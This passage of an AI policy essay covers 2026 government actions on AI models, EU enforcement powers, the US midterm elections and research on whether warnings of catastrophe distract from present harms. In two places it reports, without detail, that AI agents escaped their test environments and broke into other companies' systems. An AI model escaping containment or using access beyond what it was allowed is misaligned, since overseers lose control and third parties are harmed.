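Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. According to DW, Anthropic was to cooperate with the government on a protocol for AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. It received clearance for a general release on 8 July, twelve days after the limited release.

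The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, since no company that had watched Anthropic lose its best products would treat a request as optional. The think tank is close to the Democrats, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and objects instead to the secrecy and the lack of any law from Congress. By its count, Biden's order had placed only two main kinds of rule on AI and cloud companies, both minor compared with the new system. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October, when the think tank's Adam Conner returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

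Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a real change of direction in the June order and a security memorandum that followed four days later, though both also promise faster adoption. Caution and faster adoption conflict in practice. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of release, while the Commerce Department had just withdrawn one of them worldwide over a reported weakness in its safeguards.

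Officials now had more power over AI than in 2023, but it is hard to learn anything from how they used it. After June 2026, developers knew only that a release could go wrong, whereas Cruise and its rivals knew which rule Cruise had broken when California suspended the company.

### Europe and the November elections

The European Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, examine a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over the agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the law does not cover such tests because it exempts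 research. European law, like OpenAI's governance framework, may apply best to models that the public can already use.

Germany is planning a safety institute, but ministers have not settled its scope. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, observes that the National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but a junior minister has since described something broader. In 2026, officials in both Germany and the United States gave priority to cyberattacks, probably because they could already see that danger.

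In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a more cautious analysis published that month, found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and industry-funded ones did poorly. Any new law would still need Trump's signature.

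### Do warnings of catastrophe divert attention?

Some critics think governments were wrong to listen to the warnings of 2023. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims about a product's power but predicts disaster instead of benefits. Like the seller's claims, this criticism makes the product look more powerful than it is. The Vice podcast *Big Tech wants you to think AI will kill us all* applied the idea to talk of AI causing extinction.

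In a 2024 essay, summarised in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained that researchers who speak out against the harms of technology often study the latest fashionable invention, which few people yet use, and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now. Nordmann had raised the same concern about nanotechnology.

The first complaint has become less convincing for AI. By 2026 a model could find serious flaws in the world's software, and agents had escaped from their test environments, so people who had warned of such abilities were not merely repeating advertisements. The second complaint does not depend on the first, because even a true warning can take up time and money that other problems need.

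Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe divert attention from present harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines and then reported how much various risks worried them. Some read that AI could cause a catastrophe, some read about harm it was already doing, such as bias and misinformation, and some read about its benefits. If the claim were true, people in the first group should have worried less about present harms.

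The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and overall participants were much more concerned about present harms. In a University of Zurich summary, Emma Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another.

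The experiments are good evidence about members of the public shortly after they read a headline. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can easily worry about two things at once, but a ministry with twenty lawyers cannot draft two laws in the time it takes to draft one. Ocasio's point about the limited attention of decision-makers applies to cabinets and parliamentary committees as much as to the ferry company's board. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed citizens, so they could not measure budgets, staff or laws.

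The institutional record is mixed, but some of it supports the critics. In the autumn of 2023 the British government offered up to £400,000 for projects against bias in AI, under a programme that Kyle later cited as one of the ways his department dealt with the problem. The taskforce on advanced models had £100 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Britain's equality and data protection regulators also deal with bias and have their own budgets. In 2025 the British institute stopped working on bias but continued working on catastrophic misuse. The European Commission proposed to postpone the rules on software that screens job applicants, while the duties on the most powerful models went ahead.

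Other decisions suggest the opposite. Biden's order covered both discrimination and catastrophe, and Trump revoked all of it at once. European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, and they kept the rules on hiring. In these cases a government's general willingness to regulate AI seems to have mattered more than competition between dangers. The reasons officials gave in 2025 were growth, missing standards and dislike of censorship, and no official argued that extinction was the more urgent problem. Settling the question would require estimating what governments would have spent on present harms if nobody had warned of extinction.

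Warnings of extinction may also move the public less than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. Concern rises more when a message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. The team, which includes communications specialists, tested actual campaign messages. The candidates of November 2026 apparently reached the same view, since they talked mostly about work, bills and children.
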